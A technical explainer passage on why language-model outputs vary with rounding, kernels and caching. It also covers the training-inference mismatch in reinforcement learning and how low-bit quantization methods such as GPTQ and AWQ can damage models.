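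To find the source of the larger shift, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, which kept their coarse values but ran them through the 16-bit kernels. Over the same four task orders, 33.4% of tasks changed with this model, compared with 37.5% for the original 16-bit model and 81.9% for the 4-bit one. Most of the extra variation therefore came from the kernels for compressed weights. On the GPU she used, llama.cpp has one such kernel for up to eight tokens at a time and another for longer inputs. The first kernel produced the cached keys of generated tokens, one token at a time, while the second is used to recompute a long transcript. Both round activations to 8 bits, so a tiny difference before rounding can change the rounded value. Patodiya did not measure the effects of rounding and of switching kernels separately.

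llama.cpp also keeps whole past conversations in a second cache, which its developers added in October 2025 and left on by default. A new request may start from whichever stored conversation resembles it most, so the answer depends on what the server did earlier. When Patodiya ran the 4-bit tasks twice in succession with this cache on, 31 of 80 took a different course the second time. With it off, one did. Turning it off raised the average response time from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, whereas recomputing every prompt took 0.871 seconds. When she restored the caches to a known state before each test, the cached and uncached runs each repeated exactly but still differed from each other.

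### Kernels that ignore batch size

Repeatable answers require kernels that add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else the server is doing. Thinking Machines wrote such *batch-invariant* kernels for the three operations that add up long lists of numbers.

- **Normalization:** one core adds up each vector, even when the batch is so small that other cores sit idle.
- **Matrix multiplication:** one kernel configuration serves every input shape, which costs about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's own library.
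- **Attention:** the software writes new keys into the cache before the kernel starts, so cached and new keys form one list. The kernel then cuts that list into pieces of fixed size. A list of 1,000 keys becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free. An ordinary kernel might instead cut it into four pieces of 250 or eight of 125, depending on the load.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. To measure speed, Thinking Machines sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a later one took 42. Much of the slowdown came from an attention kernel that nobody had yet optimized.

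Serving programs adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another widely used serving program, built on the Thinking Machines kernels. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a similar mode that users must turn on. *LLM-42* (2026) objects that fixed kernels are inherently slower because they cannot adapt to the load, and that engineers must rewrite them for each new chip and model. Its system generates text with the fast kernels, checks it against a repeatable computation, and rolls back when the two disagree. It runs this check only for requests that need determinism.

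An inference engine that is deterministic in one test may not be with a different test, model or attention kernel. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared complete logits bit by bit while varying the batch, the size of the pieces the prompt was split into, the use of the cache, and whether the server processed tokens together or one at a time. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's default mode matched in 177 of 296 batch comparisons, while its deterministic mode matched in all 296 and passed the other tests too. SGLang's deterministic mode also passed with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between tokens processed together and tokens generated one at a time. On Gemma 3 4B, the deterministic modes of both programs had mismatches in every kind of test. Their own engine, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs slower than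 the default modes of vLLM and SGLang.

These modes give repeatable answers on one type of GPU. To match answers across GPU types, Yuan and colleagues store weights in BF16 but convert each table of weights to FP32 just before using it. This method, LayerCast, cut divergence to under 3.4% of problems and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition and avoided the matrix circuits. Their kernels gave identical bits on all three GPU generations in every test of the linear layers, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. The rest of the model still used ordinary kernels, and the attention kernel on one GPU caused one answer out of thousands to differ.

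### Harmless variation and real damage

Repeatable answers aren't necessarily good, since, as Qin and colleagues point out, a server that returned only zeros would be perfectly deterministic. Answers that vary can also be equally good, so the useful test for a fault is whether the changes go both ways. If rounding picks between two nearly tied tokens, it should turn about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong. The average score should then barely move, whereas a fault pushes it in one direction.

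Patodiya's results fit the first pattern. On 1,300 answers to school mathematics problems, caching changed whether the answer was correct in 20 cases. The cached answer was correct in 13 of these and the recomputed answer in seven, a split that chance could easily produce. Her first scoring program inflated the number of changes about fourfold because it marked some correct answers wrong for their formatting.

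Pape and colleagues found both patterns when they ran the same FP16 models with the same prompts in five serving programs and in Hugging Face's transformers library. The largest gap between programs was 16.6 points, on the same kind of mathematics problems, where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% in transformers and 61.9% in Ollama. Most of the gap came from hidden settings. Ollama was adding an extra start-of-text token, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It was also penalizing repeated words, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points.

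The remaining numerical differences did not consistently raise or lower scores. Turning off prefix caching raised this model's score on a science test by 3.5 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 points in llama.cpp. The test has 198 questions, so these changes equal seven questions and one question, respectively. A gap as large as 16.6 points is therefore a reason to check the prompt and settings before blaming rounding.

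Variation that is harmless on average can still harm some users. A company cannot reproduce a past answer for an audit if the server's cache has changed, and one flipped token can make an agent pick a different tool, which may change how it does the rest of its task.

### Anthropic's August 2025 failures

A model served to millions of people normally gives varied answers, which makes it hard to notice when a bug has made them worse. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of answers from Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

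| Bug | Began | Models affected | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | short requests went to servers set up for texts of a million tokens |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | a faulty configuration on TPU servers |
| Missing tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | a compiler bug in the selection of the likeliest tokens |

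Anthropic traced only the third bug to number formats. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude on Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. The model computed its probabilities in BF16, but the part of the chip that processes them works in FP32. The compiler, which translates the program for the chip, therefore converted some operations to FP32 to save time, as its default setting allows. As a result, two operations that should have identified the same most probable token ran at different precision and sometimes gave different results. When they did, the token was dropped from the list of candidates.

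For example, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4135 and the software keeps only tokens at least that probable. If it computes the threshold in BF16, 0.4135 rounds up to 0.4141. If it then compares the FP32 probabilities with that threshold, it discards the most probable token because 0.4135 is below 0.4141.

Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the token-selection code to fix the mismatch itself and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the problem. This exposed a second bug that the workaround had been hiding. The software found the most likely tokens with an *approximate top-k* operation, which is faster than an exact one but may make mistakes among the least likely candidates. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and dropped the most likely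 token.

The engineers struggled to diagnose the bug because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers reproduced the bug on Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change there on 4 September. On 12 September they also withdrew the change from Opus 3, after complaints that fitted the bug. They could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too as a precaution.

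Anthropic did not trace the other two bugs to precision. The wrong-server bug first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others got none. The output-corruption bug came from a performance optimization that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Either bug could look to a user like the same vague decline in quality as the missing tokens.

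Anthropic's usual checks did not catch the decline. Before each release, the company ran benchmarks and safety tests, engineers tried the model by hand, and a small group of users got the new version first. The benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovered from a single bad token, so a final score could look normal. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, and the reports pointed to no single cause. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made examples hard to find. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at first connected the rise with the change in load balancing.

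Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one, which slowed the model much less than it once had, and moved some other operations to FP32. It also worked with the compiler's developers on a fix. To catch future failures sooner, it wrote evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones and added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It committed to running quality tests continuously on the servers that answer real users, where the routing error had occurred.

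## Reinforcement learning when sampler and trainer round differently

Most users are unaffected when a served model rounds differently from one request to the next. In reinforcement learning, however, the model trains on its own answers, and errors from a small but consistent rounding difference between the sampler and the trainer can build up in the weights until the model gets almost every question wrong.

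### Two programs and one set of weights

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned a reward. In most of the experiments below, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a math problem. One training step has four parts.

1. A serving program such as vLLM, the *sampler*, loads the current weights and writes several answers to each question.
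2. The checker gives each answer a reward, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A training program, the *trainer*, runs the finished answers through the same weights and computes gradients that favour the rewarded ones.
4. The optimizer updates the weights and sends them to the sampler.

Teams use separate programs for sampling and training because writing answers token by token is slow. *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes about 70% of the training time, and *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 80%. The sampler therefore uses kernels built for speed, while the trainer needs kernels that support a backward pass. The trainer also processes all the tokens of an answer at once, so its kernels receive inputs of a different shape and, as with batch size on a server, add numbers in a different order. As a result, the two programs give the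 same token different probabilities even though they hold the same weights, which is called the *training-inference mismatch*.

### Why the gradient is biased

RL researchers call a model's rule for choosing tokens its *policy*. Write π(y) for the probability that the trainer gives to an answer y, and R(y) for its reward. The *policy gradient* is

gradient of the average reward = E over y from π of [ R(y) × ∇ log π(y) ]

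Here E means an average over answers, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely. A high reward pushes the weights further in that direction. The formula is correct only if the answers come from π. In practice they come from the sampler, which has slightly different probabilities μ(y), and the software computes

E over y from μ of [ R(y) × ∇ log π(y) ]

which is in general a different number.

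*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) explains the damage with a case where every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each. Sampling A contributes +0.5 to the gradient on A's logit, and sampling B contributes −0.5, so the contributions average to zero when tokens are drawn from the trainer's own probabilities. If rounding makes the sampler choose A 52% of the time, the average is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, and training raises A's probability even though A earns no more than B.

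The error then compounds. Once the trainer has moved to 52%, the sampler receives the new weights, its rounding adds the same shift again, and it chooses A about 54% of the time. Marek and Ryabinin call this *drift*. A model can learn safely from another model's answers, even if the two differ a lot, because the teacher doesn't change and the student eventually matches it. Here the teacher is a copy of the student distorted by rounding, so it changes whenever the student does.

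Many RL algorithms, including the widely used GRPO, score each answer relative to the other answers to the same question. This reduces drift but does not remove it, because the scores average to zero over the whole group of answers, whereas drift arises at each token. A half-written answer that is going well still has a positive expected score, so the trainer moves towards the sampler's distorted probabilities at that point.

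### Reweighting the answers

The classical repair is *importance sampling*, which multiplies the gradient of each answer by the *importance ratio*

w(y) = π(y) / μ(y)

In the example, A gets a weight of 0.5/0.52 = 0.96 and B gets 0.5/0.48 = 1.04, which returns the average gradient to zero. The correction removes the bias exactly, but it can make the gradient vary much more from batch to batch, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies at random by about 0.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is typically off by a factor of 1.4. If it varies by 0.1, the factor is about 24, and a single answer can outweigh the rest of its batch.

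Engineers therefore limit the ratio with a constant C. When a ratio exceeds C, *truncated* importance sampling replaces it with C, and *masked* importance sampling discards the answer or token.

| Importance ratio | Exact weight | Truncated, C = 3 | Masked, C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 3 | 0 |

Both versions accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. Using one ratio per token instead of one per answer makes the same trade. Per-token ratios stay moderate, but they don't correct for the earlier tokens also having come from the sampler. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed the truncated per-token ratio for this problem, and the developers of several open RL packages, including VeRL, SkyRL and OpenRLHF, adopted it.

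### From BF16 to FP16

In October 2025, Qi and colleagues argued that the number format was the root of the problem. To test this, they built a set of math questions on which a sound method should approach 100%. They had a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights try each question in a larger collection 40 times and kept the 1,460 that it solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts, so that every question was within the model's reach but not trivial. They then trained on these questions with two RL packages, VeRL and Oat.

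| Format and correction | Best training accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO without correction | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | collapsed |
| BF16, truncated ratio per token | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | collapsed |
| BF16, masked ratio per answer | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | stable |

On AIME 2024, which was not in the training set, the best BF16 run reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. In FP16, plain policy gradient with the exact ratio beat every BF16 method, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered any more.

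FP16's finer rounding cut the mismatch over a whole answer about 24-fold. Smaller mismatches keep the importance ratios close to 1, which reduces both the bias of an uncorrected run and the variance of a corrected one. Raising only the sampler's precision also helped. A run that trained in BF16 and sampled in FP32 showed no sign of collapse, but sampling took almost three times as long.

FP16's advantage held across several models. A 3-billion-weight model from the Llama family became unstable in BF16 after about 150 steps but trained smoothly in FP16. Qi and colleagues also trained a Qwen model with LoRA, which adjusts a small add-on set of weights. That model became unstable in BF16 after about 600 steps and trained smoothly in FP16. FP16 also did better on a 14-billion-weight model and on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights.

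### Matching the two programs bit for bit

If mismatch causes the collapse, removing it completely should prevent the collapse without any reweighting. Thinking Machines tested this with its batch-invariant kernels and a matching trainer, using an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and mathematics problems. It tracked the *KL divergence* between sampler and trainer, which measures how much their probabilities differ. Without correction, the loss and the divergence spiked around step 318 and the reward collapsed. Training went smoothly both with importance weighting, where the divergence stayed around 0.001, and with bitwise matching, where it was exactly zero.

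*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the most direct test of cause and effect. It introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, and compares it with vLLM in runs that are otherwise identical. On a 30-billion-weight Qwen mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until step 280 and then declined, ending with a validation reward of 0.067. The VeXact run reached 0.534.

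Numerical errors can also affect GRPO through its limit on how far each token's probability may move, which compares the new probability with the old one. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the limit refers to values that the sampler never used. In a run on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model, this first cut the reward from 0.87 to about 0.40 and eventually to nearly zero. Taking the old probabilities from the sampler's records avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4, while VeXact held it near 0.93. The gradients were still computed with the trainer's arithmetic, and following them did not reliably improve the sampler's output. In the first ten steps of a separate check, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, compared with none under VeXact.

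Exact matching slows reinforcement learning. In vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, the matched run on a 1.7-billion-weight model was 2.4 times slower than the ordinary one. A later project, vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026), gives sampler and trainer one shared model definition and a fixed list of choices that affect rounding, such as the kernel, the format for partial sums and the order of addition. Engineers then don't have to align two codebases by hand, but they still have to validate the kernels for each kind of model.

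### Sampling in eight and four bits

Sampling takes most of the time, so many teams want to run it in fewer bits while training in BF16, even though this widens the mismatch. Qiu and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the sampler's linear layers in FP8 and requantized the weights after every update. On an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, FP8 sampling with ratios truncated at C = 2 closely tracked the BF16 run, but accuracy was noticeably lower without the correction. Sampling was 10–20% faster on this model and 30–50% faster on the 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, where training also tracked BF16.

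Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-weight model stably for 800 steps without any correction when they quantized the sampler mildly, but uncorrected training became less stable with coarser formats. Their remedy, *score centering*, doesn't use ratios. At each token, it subtracts the average gradient that the sampler's probabilities would produce regardless of reward, which is 0.02 in the earlier example. The average covers the whole vocabulary, but the 128 most likely tokens are enough in practice. Under heavy quantization, score centering did better than truncated ratios, and its advantage grew as the sampler's format got coarser.

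Another option is to lower the precision of the trainer's forward pass to match the sampler's. In their method, QaRL, Gu and colleagues quantized the sampler's weights to 4 bits and used the same 4-bit weights in the trainer's forward pass, but kept the backward pass in full precision. On the 30-billion-weight model, the average score on mathematics tests was 52.1% with BF16 throughout, 45.7% when only the sampler was quantized, and 51.2% with QaRL. Training with QaRL was 1.3 times as fast as in BF16, compared with 1.4 times when only the sampler was quantized.

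Some of that recovery comes from QaRL's change to the training objective rather than from the matching arithmetic. Quantized samplers sometimes produce runs of garbled or repeated tokens in long answers, and these tokens have very low probabilities. Raising a token's probability by 0.03 gives a ratio of 1.04 if it started at 0.77 but 2.5 if it started at 0.02, so a few garbled tokens can dominate an update. Gu and colleagues compute one ratio for the whole answer and discard answers whose ratio falls outside a set range. *FP8 Reinforcement Learning in SkyRL* (2026), by Yao, Tang and colleagues, describes a simpler arrangement, in which the trainer runs in FP8 and sends its quantized weights and scales straight to the sampler. Training closely tracked BF16, and each step took up to 23% less time.

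### Mixture-of-experts models and the limits of FP16

A mixture-of-experts model scores its sub-networks for each token and uses the ones with the highest scores. When two sub-networks have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can make the sampler and the trainer pick different ones, which changes the numbers in every later layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues measured this in September 2026 in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. On an ordinary model, the sampler's and trainer's logits differed by small amounts consistent with BF16 rounding. On a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were also small, but a few were very large. The large differences became more common as the sampler and trainer picked different sub-networks in more layers.

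They also showed why a fixed cap on the ratio treats tokens unequally. If p is the trainer's probability for a token and the two programs' odds for it differ by a factor f, the importance ratio is

w = p + (1 − p) × f

If f = 2, the ratio w is 1.8 for a token with p = 0.2 but only 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99. A fixed cap of 2 on w doesn't affect the second token until f exceeds 101. In measurements, f depended very little on the token's probability, so it indicates an abnormal token better than w does. Yu and colleagues therefore cap f instead of w, which is equivalent to capping w at 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p). Leaving w uncapped is risky because a few tokens can account for nearly all the variance. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, f averaged about 7 but its square averaged 9.2 million.

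This correction also had a rounding problem. For tokens with p close to 1, the cap was so close to 1 that the stored log-probabilities were too coarse to represent the difference, and the software began to truncate rounding errors. Accuracy on one model dropped from 34.78% to 29.02% until Yu and colleagues set a lower limit on 1 − p.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests after training on school-level problems. Each figure is a mean over three runs.

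| Model | No correction | FP16 | Truncated ratio | Calibrated cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 30.99 | 31.02 | 31.40 | 34.78 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.83 | 36.07 | 36.02 | 37.16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.26 | 68.53 | 69.14 | 69.88 |

FP16 beat no correction by at most 0.27 points, which is no more than the spread between runs. Qi and colleagues saw a clear gain from FP16 on a 30-billion-weight model of the same family, and two differences between the experiments may explain why. They combined FP16 with importance weighting, whereas Yu and colleagues tested FP16 alone. The Qwen3 model also solved 95% of the training problems before training began, which left little room for any method to improve it. The calibrated cap led the next-best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points on each model. The results still suggest that FP16 cannot replace a correction on mixture-of-experts models,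 presumably because finer rounding makes disagreements about which sub-networks to use rarer but leaves each one just as harmful.

Two measures that use fewer resources target the choice of sub-networks directly. One records the sampler's choice and forces the trainer to use it. The other keeps the part of the model that makes the choice out of FP8. Qiu and colleagues found that computing this part in BF16 brought the mismatch close to that of a full BF16 sampler, and that FP32 gave little further improvement.

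Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may also overflow FP16's range, and the largest model they tested had 30 billion weights. Overflow already occurs in much smaller models, such as the Gemma family. Gu and colleagues got NaN gradients when they tried FP16 master weights with dynamic loss scaling, but not when they used BF16. FP16 also helps less when sampling in 4 bits, because most of the mismatch then comes from the sampler's coarse weights.

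### Whose policy to train

Importance weighting makes the gradient correct for the trainer's probabilities, but users receive answers from a serving program. Qi and colleagues call the difference between the two the *deployment gap* and cite their own results, 95% for the best BF16 correction against 99% for FP16, as evidence that it matters. The comparison does not isolate the gap, because high variance also slowed the BF16 method's learning. Later work tests the idea more directly by treating the sampler's policy as the one to improve.

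*The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIPU, a method that checks every update against the sampler. MIPU first makes an ordinary update with truncated ratios. It then loads the new weights into the sampler, generates answers to validation questions, and estimates whether the sampler does worse than the trainer's probabilities would suggest. If the shortfall exceeds a tolerance, it rolls back the update. With FP8 sampling, MIPU raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 64.42% with plain GRPO to 66.71% on a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, and from 50.86% to 53.97% on a 1.7-billion-weight one.

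MIPU's gain in stability is more convincing than its modest gain in accuracy. It was the only one of the four methods compared that did not collapse or drop sharply. Using the checks alone prevented collapse but scored only 62.81%, since rejecting bad updates does not produce good ones. A control run tested whether MIPU worked merely by making fewer updates. It rejected 67% of its updates at random, more than the 53.5% that the checks rejected, and still collapsed.

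Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, go further and use the trainer only to estimate the sampler's gradient. While the sampler generates an answer, it saves the logits and the vector entering each layer. In the forward pass, the trainer replaces its own values with the saved ones, and the backward pass runs through the trainer's operations as usual. The same technique lets gradients pass through rounding in 4-bit training.

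They tested this using a copy of the trainer with slightly altered weights as the sampler, because they could compute its true gradient. In the first layer, where the estimates were worst, the replayed gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the true one (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.43 for score centering and 0.37 for score centering with truncated ratios. They also trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with an 8-bit sampler and a 4-bit KV cache. The model solved 55.9% of validation puzzles when trained with their method and an extra step described below, and 45.6% when trained with score centering.

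Truncated ratios slowed learning in several of these experiments. Aghajohari and colleagues take this as evidence that reweighting towards the trainer is the wrong aim when people will use the sampler. The results are less clear when the sampler's weights are out of date, which happens whenever sampling and training overlap. With weights up to 63 updates old, both replay and score centering failed unless the software also reduced the influence of badly mismatched tokens. It did this in an extra step that compared the two programs' saved vectors. On the 30-billion-weight model, replay with this step only equalled score centering, and took longer to reach the same result. The quantized cache had cut that model's starting accuracy from 37% to 4%, so this test is weak evidence about realistic runs.

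The replay method also needs a lot of storage. In the Sokoban experiment, the saved vectors for 256 answers of up to 8,192 tokens could take up 370 GiB. Training with replay still ran about as fast as training with score centering, because the software moved the data while the GPUs were computing.

The two aims are closer than they seem in the dispute, because Aghajohari and colleagues proved that score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin derived as a correction for drift, gives exactly the same gradient as replaying the sampler's logits. Which policy to train depends mainly on who will run the model. A company that serves answers with the same 4-bit software it samples with has good reason to train the sampler's policy. A developer who publishes weights for others to run in several formats does not, since a model fitted to one program's rounding may gain nothing in another. For that developer,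 higher precision or exact matching is safer, provided the model fits the format and the team can accept the slowdown.

### Signs of a coming collapse

Qi and colleagues found that every run that later collapsed first showed a growing mismatch, while stable runs kept it within bounds. Before a collapse, some tokens had a probability near 1 in one program and near 0 in the other, although both had the same weights. A common way to monitor this is to take the difference d between the trainer's and the sampler's log-probability for each token, and average

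e^d − d − 1

over the batch, which estimates the KL divergence. The average of 0.001 in the corrected Thinking Machines run corresponds to a typical d of about 0.045. A single token with d = 1 contributes 0.72, but in a batch of 10,000 tokens it raises the average by only 0.00007. It is therefore worth logging the largest difference as well as the average.

Which probabilities are compared matters even more. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the divergence stayed nearly flat for 700 steps in the run that recomputed old probabilities in the trainer, while the reward was already falling. That divergence compared the trainer with its own earlier probabilities, so it could not reveal an error in the sampler. The gradient norm spiked only later. Someone watching the usual training curves would have noticed the drop in reward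 first and had no reason to suspect the arithmetic.

A rising divergence does not always mean trouble. Qiu and colleagues saw it climb throughout training on their mixture-of-experts model, in both BF16 and FP8, while accuracy kept improving. No published threshold separates a harmless rise from a dangerous one, so it helps to run the same settings briefly with a higher-precision sampler and compare. A run with good accuracy can still fail, as several of Liang and colleagues' comparison runs reached a respectable accuracy before they collapsed. Their rollback restores the optimizer's running averages along with the weights. Otherwise, Adam would scale its next updates using the gradients of the rejected step.

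## Why some low-bit weight files stop working

Someone who downloads a model in 4, 3 or 2 bits usually has only the file, whereas a team that quantizes its own sampler can compare it with the trainer at every step. The file loads and produces text at normal speed even if rounding has ruined the model. Most such files come from *post-training quantization*, which rounds the weights of a finished model without training it further.

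### How software shrinks a finished model

People who run models on their own computers mostly use GGUF files, the format of llama.cpp and of Ollama, which runs on llama.cpp. The common GGUF types divide each row of a weight table into blocks of 256 weights, and at 2 and 3 bits they divide those again into blocks of 16. Each small block has its own scale, which llama.cpp also rounds to save space. A 2-bit weight has only four possible levels.

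The name of a GGUF file can understate how many bits it uses per weight. Q2_K and Q3_K_M are recipes that choose a type for each weight table and give sensitive tables more bits. For Llama 2 7B, the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists 3.35 bits per weight for Q2_K, 3.91 for Q3_K_M and 4.84 for Q4_K_M.

A layer multiplies each weight by an activation, so an error in a weight matters more when its activation is large. Plain rounding ignores activations and treats all weights in a block as equally important. Suppose two weights, 0.9 and 0.3, share a scale and can be stored only as −1, 0 or 1, and their activations are 1 and 10. The correct output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.9. A scale of 0.9 gives the smallest rounding error, but it rounds 0.3 to 0, so the output is 0.9. Calibration avoids this by measuring the activations on sample text before rounding.

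llama.cpp stores these measurements in an *importance matrix*, or imatrix. When it chooses a block's scale, it weights each rounding error by the average square of the activation. In the example, errors on the second weight then count 100 times as much, so the best scale is about 0.31. Both weights become 0.31 and the output is 3.4. Qwen's guide to making such files recommends calibration text that resembles the intended use.

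AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) rescales weights before rounding them. It multiplies an important column of weights by a factor and divides the matching activations by the same factor, which leaves the output before rounding unchanged. With a factor of 3, the second weight becomes 0.9 and its activation 3.33. With a scale of 0.9, both weights now round without error, and the output is exactly 3.9.

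*AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the accuracy of a low-bit model can depend heavily on which weights are protected from rounding. Rounding the 6.7-billion-weight model OPT-6.7B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.9 to 23.5. Keeping the 1% of weight channels with the largest activations in FP16 lowered it to 11.4, while keeping the 1% with the largest weights lowered it only to 22.4, little better than a random choice. Multiplying the high-activation channels by 2 before rounding gave 11.9 with every weight in 3 bits. A factor of 4 did slightly worse because it increased the largest weight in about a fifth of the blocks, which made the rounding of the other weights in those blocks coarser.

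GPTQ works differently. It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to cancel the error. Take weights of 0.34 and 0.54, a rounding step of 0.2, and two activations that are nearly always equal. Separate rounding gives 0.4 and 0.6, a sum of 1.0 instead of 0.88. GPTQ rounds the first weight up to 0.4, lowers the second by the same 0.06 to 0.48, and rounds that to 0.4. The sum is 0.8, which is closer. In general, after rounding weight q it changes the remaining weights by

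−(w_q − round(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

where H = 2XXᵀ and X holds the layer's input activations on the calibration text. H records which activations tend to rise and fall together, and so which weights can make up for one another.

This calculation can fail numerically. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) found that repeated updates of H⁻¹ accumulate rounding errors. In models with more than a few billion weights, these errors almost certainly spoil the matrix for at least a few layers. The adjustments then push weights in the wrong direction, which can make the layer arbitrarily bad. Adding 1% of the average diagonal value to the diagonal of H was enough for small models. For large ones, they also replaced the repeated updates with a more stable method, the Cholesky decomposition. With these changes, GPTQ could quantize a model of 175 billion weights in about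 four GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues object that GPTQ can fit its calibration text too closely, whereas AWQ uses that text only to measure average activation size.

### A few numbers that matter most

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found an extreme case of unequal importance in the vectors that pass between the layers of LLaMA2-7B. For one short text, these vectors held about 40,000 numbers with a median size of 0.2, but up to four were far larger, the largest about 2,600. These *massive activations* always appeared at the same two positions in the vectors for the first token and the first full stop or line break.

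Setting the four values to zero at a single layer made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Replacing each with its average over 100 texts changed almost nothing, so the model uses them as constants. They also draw most of the attention to their tokens.

Massive activations make it risky to quantize activations with one shared scale. If software stored those 40,000 numbers in signed 4-bit levels, the scale would be about 375 (the largest magnitude, roughly 2,600, divided by 7). Every number with a magnitude below 187 would then become zero, which in this text means all but the four massive activations. GPTQ and AWQ files avoid this problem by keeping activations in 16 bits.

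*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later traced these values to a single number in the input of one feed-forward layer, at a position fixed for each model. When that number is extreme enough, the layer's output contains massive activations. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) analyzed tokens with unusually large vectors and used the analysis to improve quantization.

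Some weights are equally critical. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, reported that zeroing a single weight can raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the weight positions from the original study. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing one weight in Mistral 7B cut its accuracy on a school science test from 80% to 26%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

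They also zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, with no measurable effect, and concluded that not every model has super weights. But they picked those weights by size, while the original study found its super weights by looking for spikes in the activations. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out critical weights in these models that are not the largest.

Rounding seldom removes a super weight that is the largest in its block, because the largest weight sets the scale. It damages the neighbouring weights instead, as with the weight of 1.4 in the first section. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar imbalance in mixture-of-experts models, where a very small number of sub-networks play a pivotal role.

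### Texts that suffer under every method

The damage also depends on the text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, used several methods to quantize four models with 7 to 70 billion weights to 3 and 4 bits, and measured how much worse each version predicted 10,000 web documents. The methods tended to do worst on the same documents, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.82 across 50 pairs of methods.

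The documents that suffered most had unusually small internal values in the original model, especially in its last layers. This is surprising because large activations amplify errors in the weights. The explanation is that normalization rescales the entries and multiplies each one by a learned weight, which in the last layers is often smallest for the entry with the largest outliers.

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (20, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1, 1). RMSNorm divides the first by 10.0 and the second by 1.3. In this example, the learned weight is 0.1 for the first entry of each vector and 1 for the others.

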